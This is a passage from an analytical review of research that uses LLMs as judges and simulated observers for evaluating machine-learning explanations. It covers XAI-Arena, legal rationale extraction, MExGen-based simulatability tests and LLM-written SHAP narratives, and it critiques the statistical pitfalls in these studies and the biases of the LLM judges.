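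GPT-4o's F values for the ratings are about 190 to 260 times as large as people's. GPT-4o may have separated the conditions more sharply than people did, but much of the gap probably comes from its giving nearly the same answers every time. Its F value of exactly 1.00 for accuracy also suggests this. The 38 runs and three conditions give 114 accuracy figures, and F would be exactly 1.00 if 113 of them were identical and one differed.

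People who rate the same explanation differ for two reasons. Each person has lasting tendencies, such as being generous or disliking tables, and each answer also has some random variation. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the lasting tendencies across judges and $\sigma_e$ that of the random variation. The error variance of an average of 38 ratings is then

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}{38} \ \text{ for 38 people,} \qquad \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{38} \ \text{ for one model sampled 38 times}$$

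Averaging partly cancels out the people's tendencies, but the model has the same tendency in every run, so adding runs doesn't reduce it. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.8 points and $\sigma_e$ is 0.3, the standard error is 0.14 for the people and 0.80 for the model. Treating the 38 runs as independent judges would give a standard error of about 0.05 for the model, which is 16 times too small.

Repeated runs measure how GPT-4o tends to answer this prompt. A tiny p-value shows that GPT-4o would probably distinguish between the same explanations again, but not that another LLM would. Mistral's ratings often differed significantly from GPT-4o's.

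Using several LLMs helps, though perhaps less than using several people. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people disagreed with each other about explanations of recommendations substantially more than LLMs did. Low disagreement among LLMs could mean that they are reliable or that they share biases. In that study, people and LLMs agreed only on the rank of the baseline condition, although both rated longer explanations higher.

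Wang and colleagues recommend using LLM judges alongside human evaluation. They think LLMs are useful for ratings such as satisfaction but not ready to replace people.

### Eight qualities and four personas

*XAI-Arena* is a much larger study with a newer model. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of four types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on synthetic data and three real datasets. The explanations came from five methods:

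- SHAP and LIME score the features behind one prediction.
- DiCE lists changes to the input that would change the prediction. For example, it might show that a customer with higher total charges would be predicted to leave.
- Partial dependence plots show how a model's predictions change as one feature changes.
- Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when the values of one feature are shuffled.

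GPT-5.4 scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on simplicity, clarity, task adequacy (whether it gives enough information to judge the prediction), trust calibration (whether it helps the reader trust the model neither too much nor too little), actionability, transparency, faithfulness and overall interpretability. It rated every explanation four times, each time under a different persona, or role, that the prompt assigned to it: machine learning developer, data scientist, manager and end user.

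The personas had a large effect on simplicity ratings. The end user's scores were 1.84 points lower than the developer's on average, and persona accounted for about 71% of the variation. It accounted for only 7% of the variation in faithfulness ratings and 4% in transparency ratings.

Fleischhauer and colleagues see this as support for matching explanations to their readers, and they note that it fits earlier research with people. But the end-user prompt describes someone with "no technical background" who wants a clear, simple explanation, so the lower scores for simplicity show that GPT-5.4 followed the description. The study did not compare the personas with people in those roles, which would be necessary to find out whether GPT-5.4 reproduces the opinions of real end users.

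The researchers recruited 48 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and compared their ratings with GPT-5.4's. The comparison used four text explanations of predictions for a single telephone customer. SHAP and DiCE had each explained the predictions of a neural network and of XGBoost. For each explanation, the researchers averaged the people's ratings on each of eight qualities, and averaged GPT-5.4's ratings over the four personas. The 32 resulting pairs of averages had a rank correlation of 0.693.

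### How a judge can score well without ranking explanations

A correlation of 0.693 sounds as if GPT-5.4 could tell which explanations people prefer. But the 32 pairs mix two kinds of agreement: agreement about which explanation is better, and agreement about which qualities tend to get high scores. Suppose that people and an LLM judge give these average ratings:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Explanation 4 |
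|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, people | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Clarity, judge | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Faithfulness, people | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Faithfulness, judge | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Actionability, people | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Actionability, judge | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The judge reverses people's ranking of the explanations on every quality, so its correlation with people is −1 within each quality. Over all 12 pairs, however, the correlation is 0.79, because people and the judge both rate clarity highest and actionability lowest. With eight qualities as well separated as these, the same judge would reach 0.97. A judge that gave every explanation the same score for a given quality, without reading any explanations, would reach 0.99.

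GPT-5.4's average scores over all the text explanations differed a lot between qualities, from 2.89 for actionability to 5.70 for clarity. If people also find explanations more clear than actionable, some of the 0.693 comes from that shared view. That view is probably correct, but it doesn't help anyone choose between SHAP and DiCE.

The correlations for individual qualities remove this effect. For seven of the eight, they were:

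| Quality | Rank correlation over four explanations |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.80 |
| Interpretability | 0.63 |
| Clarity | 0.39 |
| Trust calibration | 0.20 |
| Actionability | −0.89 |

Their average is 0.45, so GPT-5.4 may well have some ability to rank the explanations. But with only four items, a judge that put them in random order would match people's order perfectly one time in 24 and would get 0.8 or more one time in six. Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory for this reason.

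With four items, the actionability figure (−0.894 before rounding) is possible only if one side, people or GPT-5.4, has two tied pairs and the other side puts those pairs in the opposite order. The two explanations that people found more actionable were therefore the two that GPT-5.4 found less actionable. The split was probably between the methods, because GPT-5.4 generally rated DiCE as more actionable than SHAP. If so, the participants found SHAP more actionable, and a company that relied on GPT-5.4 to choose the more actionable explanation for this customer would have chosen the one its readers found less actionable.

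Researchers who evaluate machine translation have dealt with the same problem for years. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes a correlation pooled over all translations from one computed separately for each source sentence and then averaged. Pooling can reward a metric that predicts which sentences are hard to translate, even if it can't separate good translations of a sentence from bad ones. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites research showing that pooling can make comparisons between metrics unfair.

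One remedy is to include a judge that deliberately lacks the information it needs. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" metrics, two of which score a translation without access to it. One uses only the source text and the other only a reference translation, so each gives every translation of a sentence the same score. If a sentinel does well, the evaluation is rewarding something other than the ability to judge translations. The equivalent for XAI-Arena would be a judge that gives every explanation the average score for each quality. Its correlation with the 48 people's ratings would show how much of the 0.693 correlation GPT-5.4 could have reached without comparing explanations.

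### Rated and measured faithfulness

Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with two kinds of measurement on the explained models. This comparison matters more than the ratings' agreement with people, because the 48 participants saw only the explanations, so their faithfulness ratings are ratings of plausibility.

The first, called MoRF ("most relevant first"), works like the deletion test that Zhou and colleagues used on GPT-4o's scores for medical texts. It removes features in order of importance and records how much the model's output drops after each removal.

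Fleischhauer and colleagues use the area under the curve of drops in output, so a larger area means a more faithful explanation, and a good judge's ratings should correlate positively with it. (When researchers plot the remaining output instead, a smaller area is better.) GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of −0.127 overall. The correlation was −0.004 for classification alone and −0.156 for regression alone, neither of them significant. The ratings therefore contained almost no information about which explanations had found the influential features, and if anything GPT-5.4 rated the more faithful explanations slightly lower.

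The other measurement was stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Rank stability compares the order of the features before and after the change. Its correlation with GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings was 0.749, and the correlations for two other measures of stability were 0.738 and 0.664.

Stability is desirable, but a stable method can be unfaithful. A method that ignored the model and always put income first would be perfectly stable. The high correlations may not even show that GPT-5.4 recognised stable explanations. Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that SHAP was generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME, which could account for part of the correlation. This is the pooling problem again. Suppose a judge looks only at the name of the method and gives every SHAP explanation 5 and every LIME explanation 3. If half of the explanations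 come from each method, and every SHAP explanation is more stable than every LIME explanation, the correlation between rating and stability would be 0.87.

Each prompt to GPT-5.4 included the name of the method that had produced the explanation. The method accounted for about 87% of the variation in GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings, and SHAP's average was 2.23 points above LIME's on the seven-point scale. GPT-5.4 has probably read many comparisons of the two methods, so its ratings may reflect their reputations. Researchers could test this by putting the explanations in a common format and swapping the names. If the ratings followed the names, they would provide little information about the individual explanations.

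SHAP's good reputation may be deserved, and a judge with no other evidence could reasonably rely on it. But adding a plot to the text also raised the average rating on all eight qualities, including faithfulness, even though plotting scores does not make them more accurate.

Other LLMs partly agreed with GPT-5.4 on faithfulness. Over the 9,988 text prompts, its ratings had a correlation of 0.707 with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.569 with those of Mistral Small 4. They may agree because all three respond to the method's name in similar ways. On overall interpretability, which depends only on the reader's impression, the correlation between Claude and Mistral was −0.015.

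### What a judge could detect from the explanation alone

The limit on LLM attributors that read only text also applies to judges. In the sorting example, scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 are correct for model A but wrong for model B, which ignores case by default. If both models write the same function, the judge receives identical text, so it can't rate the attribution as faithful for A and unfaithful for B.

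A judge can still catch some errors by reading, such as SHAP values that don't add up as they should or an explanation that attributes the prediction to a column the model never received. If the prompt contained the coefficients of a linear model, the judge could also calculate the contributions itself. But if a wrong attribution is consistent and well presented, only a test on the explained model will reveal the mistake.

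Explanations that merely sound right can also distort judgements of the answers they accompany. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests LLMs that judge answers to questions about images. When the researchers changed only the explanations, the judges' verdicts on the answers shifted, and the size of the shift varied between judges and datasets.

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* that faithfulness and stability depend only on the explanation and the model, so a program can compute them, while plausibility depends on the user and requires human feedback. Their system, REX, receives a SHAP explanation and its measured faithfulness and stability. It learns from labelled examples when to withhold a prediction because the explanation is poor.

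On five datasets, REX distinguished good explanations from poor ones with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.99. A competing method trained only on human-style judgements of plausibility scored 0.60 on the dataset where REX scored 0.67, and 0.58 on one where REX scored 0.94. The comparison favours REX because the researchers labelled an explanation as good only if it passed thresholds for faithfulness and stability, and REX received both measurements as inputs. They also simulated the human judgements in these tests. Still, with this design nobody has to estimate faithfulness by eye. An LLM judge could provide the plausibility judgements if its ratings matched those of the intended users.

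Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using LLM ratings for large-scale screening, to find patterns and flag explanations that people should examine more closely. They do not propose replacing human evaluation, and describe LLM ratings, human ratings and technical measurements as complementary. Screening for clarity seems reasonable on this evidence, but screening for faithfulness is riskier because an explanation can be faithful to a model and still look like nonsense.

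### Passages from human rights cases

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) had found a violation, and used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC learns to mask the text so that the passages left unmasked preserve the prediction, and removing those passages weakens it. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case, including LIME and integrated gradients, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

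A legal expert then reviewed the passages from ten cases without seeing the rest of the text. For each case, the expert decided whether the passages together supported the finding of a violation, and whether they were sufficient to infer one. The table compares these verdicts with measured faithfulness. Higher is better for the sufficiency measure here, unlike the one used by DeYoung and colleagues.

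| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the expert's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | not reviewed |

MaRC had the best faithfulness scores of all the methods tested, yet the expert rejected most of its passages. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or pieces of dates and section numbers. The faithfulness scores partly reflect how the methods select passages, since MaRC selects for both properties that the scores measure and ISR selects for something close to comprehensiveness. When the researchers removed the important words and retrained the classifier, neither method was best. But if the classifier did rely on fragments like these, a judge who rated them unfaithful because they made no sense would be wrong about the classifier.

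Namazov and colleagues asked three LLMs (Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B) the same two questions as the expert, which concern only whether the passages make a convincing legal case, not whether they are faithful. The LLMs reviewed 30 sets of passages, including those that another expert had selected by hand from each of the ten cases. In one condition, the prompt included the reviewing expert's verdicts and comments on four other cases. The table gives the kappa between each LLM and the expert.

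| LLM judge | Sufficient, no examples | Sufficient, four examples | Supportive, no examples | Supportive, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

A kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 is conventionally considered fair agreement, so the best result is at the top of that range. It is based on only 30 items, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.05 (almost no agreement) to 0.71 (good agreement).

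A simple rule that accepted every hand-picked set and rejected every machine-extracted one might have done better than the LLMs. If the expert accepted eight of the ten hand-picked sets and the four machine-extracted sets that did not fail both tests, this rule would have a kappa of 0.57. The human selections were usually whole paragraphs or long, continuous passages, so the rule could recognise them by checking for complete sentences, without any knowledge of the law. The study did not include such a baseline.

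Without examples, the LLMs were also inconsistent with each other, with a kappa between pairs of 0.19 to 0.27 on sufficiency. When the researchers gave them examples with a polished version of the expert's comments, the kappa between pairs rose to between 0.48 and 0.87, but their agreement with the expert stayed between 0.19 and 0.27. High agreement between LLMs would therefore have been a misleading sign of quality.

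An LLM can reach the same verdict as the expert for a different reason. For a case about a flat in Moscow, ISR returned 25 fragments that the expert dismissed as random words. All three LLMs also rejected them. Most of their explanations mentioned missing information or incoherence, but Gemma, when given no examples, wrote that the fragments described a property dispute and eviction, not interference with private or family life. This reason is poor because the article in question also protects a person's home, so an eviction can fall within it, but Gemma's verdict still counts as agreement.

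The expert's verdicts are also an uncertain standard because they come from one person. In a separate exercise, several legal experts judged individual passages from five cases. Their agreement was 0.73 for MaRC's passages and 0.53 for ISR's, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody measured how well experts agree on the two questions that the LLMs answered, so there is no human benchmark for the 0.40.

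Namazov and colleagues conclude that current open-weight LLMs are not reliable enough to judge explanations in the legal domain, and they advise caution with any results from such judges. They tested models released in 2023 and 2024 and excluded proprietary ones so that others could reproduce the work. Newer LLMs may well do better, but showing this with the alternative annotator test would take at least three experts and at least 50 sets of passages, and the existing study already cost thousands of euros.

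## Predicting a model's output from its attributions

In a simulatability test, a judge uses an explanation instead of rating it. The judge predicts the model's output, once without the explanation and once with it, and the explanation is scored by how much it improves the judge's accuracy.

For the sorting prompt, the observer might predict whether deleting the sentence about capital letters will change the code. It does for model A but not for model B, which ignores case anyway. If both models write the same function and half the cases come from each, an observer who sees only the prompt and the function will be right 50% of the time on average. An observer who also sees the sentence's Shapley value, 0.3 for A and 0 for B, can be right every time, a gain of 50 percentage points.

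The correct answers come from the explained model's behaviour, not from anyone's opinion. But the gain in prediction accuracy from seeing an explanation also depends on the observer. If there is no gain, either the explanation contained nothing useful or the observer failed to use it.

### From human observers to LLMs

Hase and Bansal tested explanations with human observers in an influential 2020 study, which Urban (2026) describes in *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna. Participants predicted a model's outputs from the inputs alone, studied explanations of other examples, and then predicted the same outputs again. Most of the explanation methods did not clearly improve their predictions.

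Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers began to train models as observers. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares one such observer with the people in Hase and Bansal's study. Given LIME explanations, people predicted 81.9% of outputs correctly, and the trained observer predicted all of them after 100 training examples. Both did worse with another method, Anchors, so the two methods ranked the same for the observer as for people. But the task was much easier for the observer, perhaps because it saw an explanation of the output it had to predict. LIME's scores roughly add up to that output, so the observer could have learned to predict it by adding them.

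*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) warned that an observer's success does not count in favor of an explanation if the explanation gives the output away or the observer could have guessed the output from the input. In 2022, Pruthi and colleagues trained small student models to imitate a larger teacher and checked whether the teacher's explanations improved the imitation. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) also uses trained observers, one with attributions and one without. Urban points out that such results may depend on how well the student learns.

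An LLM can read an explanation without any special training. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measured how well LLM observers agreed with human ones. According to Urban, GPT-4 came close to human observers on classification tasks.

### Picking one model's summary out of five

Urban tested an LLM observer on news summaries. The explained model was DistilBART, a small model trained to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. The observer was Selene-1-Mini, an 8-billion-parameter LLM trained to evaluate text. Nobody can predict a summary word for word, so the observer had to pick DistilBART's summary of each article from five candidates. The other four were a summary by Llama-3-8B, one by Flan-T5-XL, the human-written summary from the dataset, and the human-written summary of an unrelated article.

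Each prompt began with three similar articles and DistilBART's summaries of them, so that the judge could learn how DistilBART summarizes. In the second phase, the prompt also identified the sentences or phrases in those articles that had most affected its summaries, according to MExGen's deletion tests. The judge received no attributions for the new article.

The table shows how often it picked the right summary, with the standard deviation between runs. Random choice would be right 20% of the time.

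| Attributions in the prompt | Validation set (100 articles, 5 runs) | Test set (200 articles, 3 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% ± 2.2 | 6.2% ± 0.6 |
| Top sentence | 6.8% ± 1.9 | 5.8% ± 0.8 |
| Top two sentences | 7.8% ± 2.2 | 6.8% ± 0.3 |
| Top phrase from each selected sentence | 6.0% ± 2.5 | 4.2% ± 0.8 |
| Top two phrases from each selected sentence | 8.6% ± 2.4 | 4.5% ± 2.3 |

With the best format on the validation set, the judge was right on about two more articles in 100, which is within the variation between runs. On the test set, it was right on about four fewer articles in 200 when given phrases, and Urban does not consider any of the test-set differences statistically significant. The runs differed only in the order of the candidates, so the standard deviations understate the uncertainty. A different sample of 200 articles could easily move a rate of 6.2% by another 1.7 points.

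The judge did worse than chance because it chose Llama-3's summary about 83% of the time. In all four examples printed in the thesis, that summary is the longest. If the longest summary was never DistilBART's, discarding it and guessing among the other four would be right 25% of the time, about four times as often as the judge.

### Taking away the judge's favourite

Urban removed Llama-3's summary and repeated the test on the validation set. Without attributions, the judge chose the human-written summary 41.6% of the time, DistilBART's 32.2% and Flan-T5's 26.0%. With the top two sentences, DistilBART's share rose to 34.6%, again within the variation between runs. Urban compares these figures with a chance level of 25%, but the judge almost never chose the unrelated summary. Guessing among the other three would give 33%, so the results don't show that the judge recognised DistilBART.

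In another variation, each of the three worked examples included Llama-3's summary, labelled as not written by the target model. This raised accuracy from 6.4% to 11.4%, the largest improvement in the five-way test. Adding attributions to this prompt lowered accuracy to 9.2% with sentence attributions and 8.0% with phrase attributions.

Five candidates might have been too many for a small model, so Urban also had the judge choose between two summaries at a time. DistilBART's summary beat Llama-3's for 17 of the 200 test articles without attributions and 24 with them. It beat the human-written summary 99 times without attributions and 100 times with them, and Flan-T5's 108 and 117 times, respectively. Llama-3 also lost slightly more often to the other two candidates when the prompt contained attributions, although neither was the right answer. The attributions may therefore have slightly weakened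 the judge's preference for Llama-3 without helping it recognise DistilBART's summary.

Urban attributes this preference mainly to training on human feedback, which rewards fluent, detailed text. He cites earlier research in which weaker judges preferred an answer padded without new information more than 91% of the time. Selene's prompt included an instruction not to choose a summary for its fluency or detail, but this had little effect. For an article about the Duchess of Cambridge appearing in *Vogue*, Selene wrote that the target model's summaries were concise and lacked embellishment, but then picked the longest and most detailed candidate.

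Familiarity could also contribute, because Selene is a version of Llama 3.1. Urban thinks this is not the main cause, since Selene favored the human-written summaries once Llama-3's was removed. But that preference was much weaker. Selene chose them 42% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing among three options. Testing Selene on short summaries from Llama-3 and long ones from an unrelated model would separate the two explanations.

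### Lead bias and content overlap

Urban also identifies two reasons why the attributions themselves were of little use. One is lead bias. News articles put the main facts first, so every competent summariser relies on the opening sentences. For an article about a baking contest, MExGen ranked the first two sentences highest, but all four relevant candidates used information from them, so DistilBART's reliance on them did not distinguish it from the other models.

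The other is content overlap, which affects phrases. In an article about a police raid, the top phrases were "possession of a Class A drug with intent to supply" and "The boys, aged 13, 15, and 16". DistilBART condensed them to three teenage boys and a drugs raid, while Llama-3 copied both almost word for word. A judge looking for the important phrases would therefore find them in Llama-3's summary, which is the wrong one.

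Lead bias is a convincing explanation, but the evidence for content overlap is weaker. The prompt included attributions only for the worked examples, so the judge could not have searched the new candidates for highlighted phrases. At most, it could have inferred from the examples that the target model copies important phrases, and DistilBART's summaries in those examples would often have contradicted that. If the phrases had pushed the judge towards Llama-3, Llama-3's share of the choices should have risen. On the test set it fell from 84.5% to between 82.0% and 82.8%, while the human-written and Flan-T5 summaries gained. Llama-3's share did rise when Urban added phrases to the prompt with the labelled counterexamples, so content overlap may have influenced the judge there.

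### Noise, bias or the wrong task

The attributions may have been noisy. Urban did not measure how faithful they were to DistilBART, though MExGen's good results in earlier deletion tests suggest that the sentence scores were reasonable. The phrase scores are more doubtful because the code printed in the thesis gives each important sentence to the explainer without the rest of the article. The phrase scores therefore appear to explain the summary DistilBART would write of that one sentence, which may differ from its summary of the article.

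The judge's bias is much better documented. The judge picks the same candidate more than 73% of the time in every version of the five-way test, so it is a poor instrument for detecting whether an explanation is informative. Its largest response to any hint in that test was five points. Urban argues that a low starting accuracy doesn't matter because the test measures only the change, but that would be true only if the judge could respond to good evidence.

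The task was also a poor match for the explanations. Attributions show which content a model used, but these summarisers differed mainly in how they wrote, so even an unbiased observer with perfect attributions would have struggled. DistilBART, for instance, often invents facts. It summarised an article about a new football director as news of the manager's contract, and no passage in the article could have revealed that habit.

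A few more conditions would separate these causes. Urban proposes replacing the attributions with descriptions of style, such as a tendency to invent details. If the judge still failed with an accurate description, its bias would be the main obstacle. Giving the judge randomly chosen sentences in place of MExGen's would show whether the selection mattered.

The study tested one small judge, compressed to save memory, on one explained model and one dataset. No people took the test, so the study can't show that human observers would have done better.

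### Question answering, where attributions helped

MExGen's attributions did better in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three small LLMs answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a question and one LLM's answer, then predicted that LLM's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 question pairs.

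| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top-ranked evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The substantial gain from the top sentence may come from learning about the passage rather than about the explained model. The observer's prompt, as printed in the paper, does not include the passage, so a quoted sentence also gives the observer information about the text and may even contain the answer to the second question. Random sentences added only about 4.5 points for Llama 3, so MExGen's choice clearly mattered, but this could be because the top sentences contained more of the facts that people ask about.

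Hong and Roth checked the step-by-step reasoning by giving the observer one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Qwen's reasoning raised accuracy on Llama 3's answers by 22.8 points, almost as much as Llama 3's own reasoning did. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answers. They did not run this check with attributions.

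The benefit also depended on the observer. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the top sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama 3. Student models trained on explanations that quoted the top sentences gained almost nothing.

### Observers that solve the task themselves

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs predict the outputs of text classifiers. The prompts with attributions contained 20 example texts, each with the classifier's output and LIME's word scores, followed by a new text. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. An observer that always gave the correct label would therefore score only 50%.

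On film reviews, the observers mostly judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's mistakes. Given only the names of the classes, all four matched the correct label more than 90% of the time, but they never matched the classifier's output more than 53% of the time, whatever explanation they received. In a related test, an explicit instruction to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

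Averaged over six datasets, attributions significantly raised the accuracy of only one of the four observers, Qwen-3.5-9B. They significantly lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, the model Selene was made from, which adds to the suspicion that Urban's judge was part of the problem. The test also could not rank attribution methods. Poché and colleagues compared ten of them using Qwen, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant.

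Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" stops an observer from simply classifying the text, but it creates another shortcut. In tests of concept-based explanations, the one that scored highest only gave the hidden name of the class. Researchers had warned about this kind of leak in 2020. Poché and colleagues recommend using harder tasks and including more of the classifier's errors. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

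### Well-written narratives that did not help

Attributions are often hard to read, so some systems have an LLM turn them into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such narratives improve decisions. An XGBoost model forecast a household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values for 60 forecasts into short narratives. In an earlier study, narratives by these two LLMs had average quality ratings of 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5.

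The same two LLMs then acted as the readers and made 2,730 judgements. In every comparison below, they had the SHAP values both with and without the narrative, so the difference is its effect.

| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast moves when three features change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
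| Judge the size of an error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is significant, but the uncertainty is wide, so narratives may still help. The judges scored 39.2% in one experiment and 47.9% in the next with apparently identical information, a larger gap than any narrative produced in those rows.

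Only the task of predicting how the forecast moves closely matches simulatability. Lukassen and colleagues also describe judging the size of the error as a simulatability test, but the error depends on how much electricity the household actually used, which an explanation of the model can't reveal. The judges were also poor at this task. It had four categories of error, and always answering "medium" would have been right for 29 of the 60 forecasts, or 48.3%.

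The result for corrupted data is significant and more worrying. The researchers replaced the figures for earlier weeks with values too low for winter or too high for summer. The SHAP values correctly described how the model used these figures, and the narratives presented the figures as if nothing were wrong. Readers accepted 85% of the corrupted forecasts with a narrative and 70% without one, so a narrative can be faithful to the model and still make a bad forecast look trustworthy.

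In the second experiment, some readers received a narrative written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text to read raised confidence, regardless of its content. The effect is small, though, and the increase with the wrong narrative was not quite statistically significant.

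### Do LLM observers behave like people?

Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent narratives would sway people even more, but they did not test this with human participants. They cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* as evidence that LLMs reproduce people's broad conclusions about explanations but are less reliable at checking numbers. *ConSim* (2025), which introduced the method that Poché and colleagues repeated, treats LLM observers as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

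In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and LLMs as observers, using LLMs' explanations of their own answers instead of attributions. Observers saw a yes-or-no question and an LLM's answer, then predicted how the LLM would answer an altered version. The people predicted GPT-4's answers for 50 questions, each altered in seven ways, and explained their guesses in writing. The LLMs' explanations made both people and LLM observers more accurate, but the size of the gain depended strongly on how the researchers had altered the question.

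Explanations from three LLMs raised the accuracy of LLM judges by an average of about 15 points for a stronger judge and 31 for a weaker one. Part of that gain may come from how the researchers counted. On one type of question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, worse than a coin toss. It could apparently decline to predict, so an explanation could raise its accuracy just by getting it to answer.

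People and LLMs may make different predictions even if explanations help both. Suppose people answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an LLM answers 80% correctly and errs independently of them. They will then agree on 56% of the questions, so agreement would have to be clearly higher than 56% to be evidence that the LLM predicts as people do.
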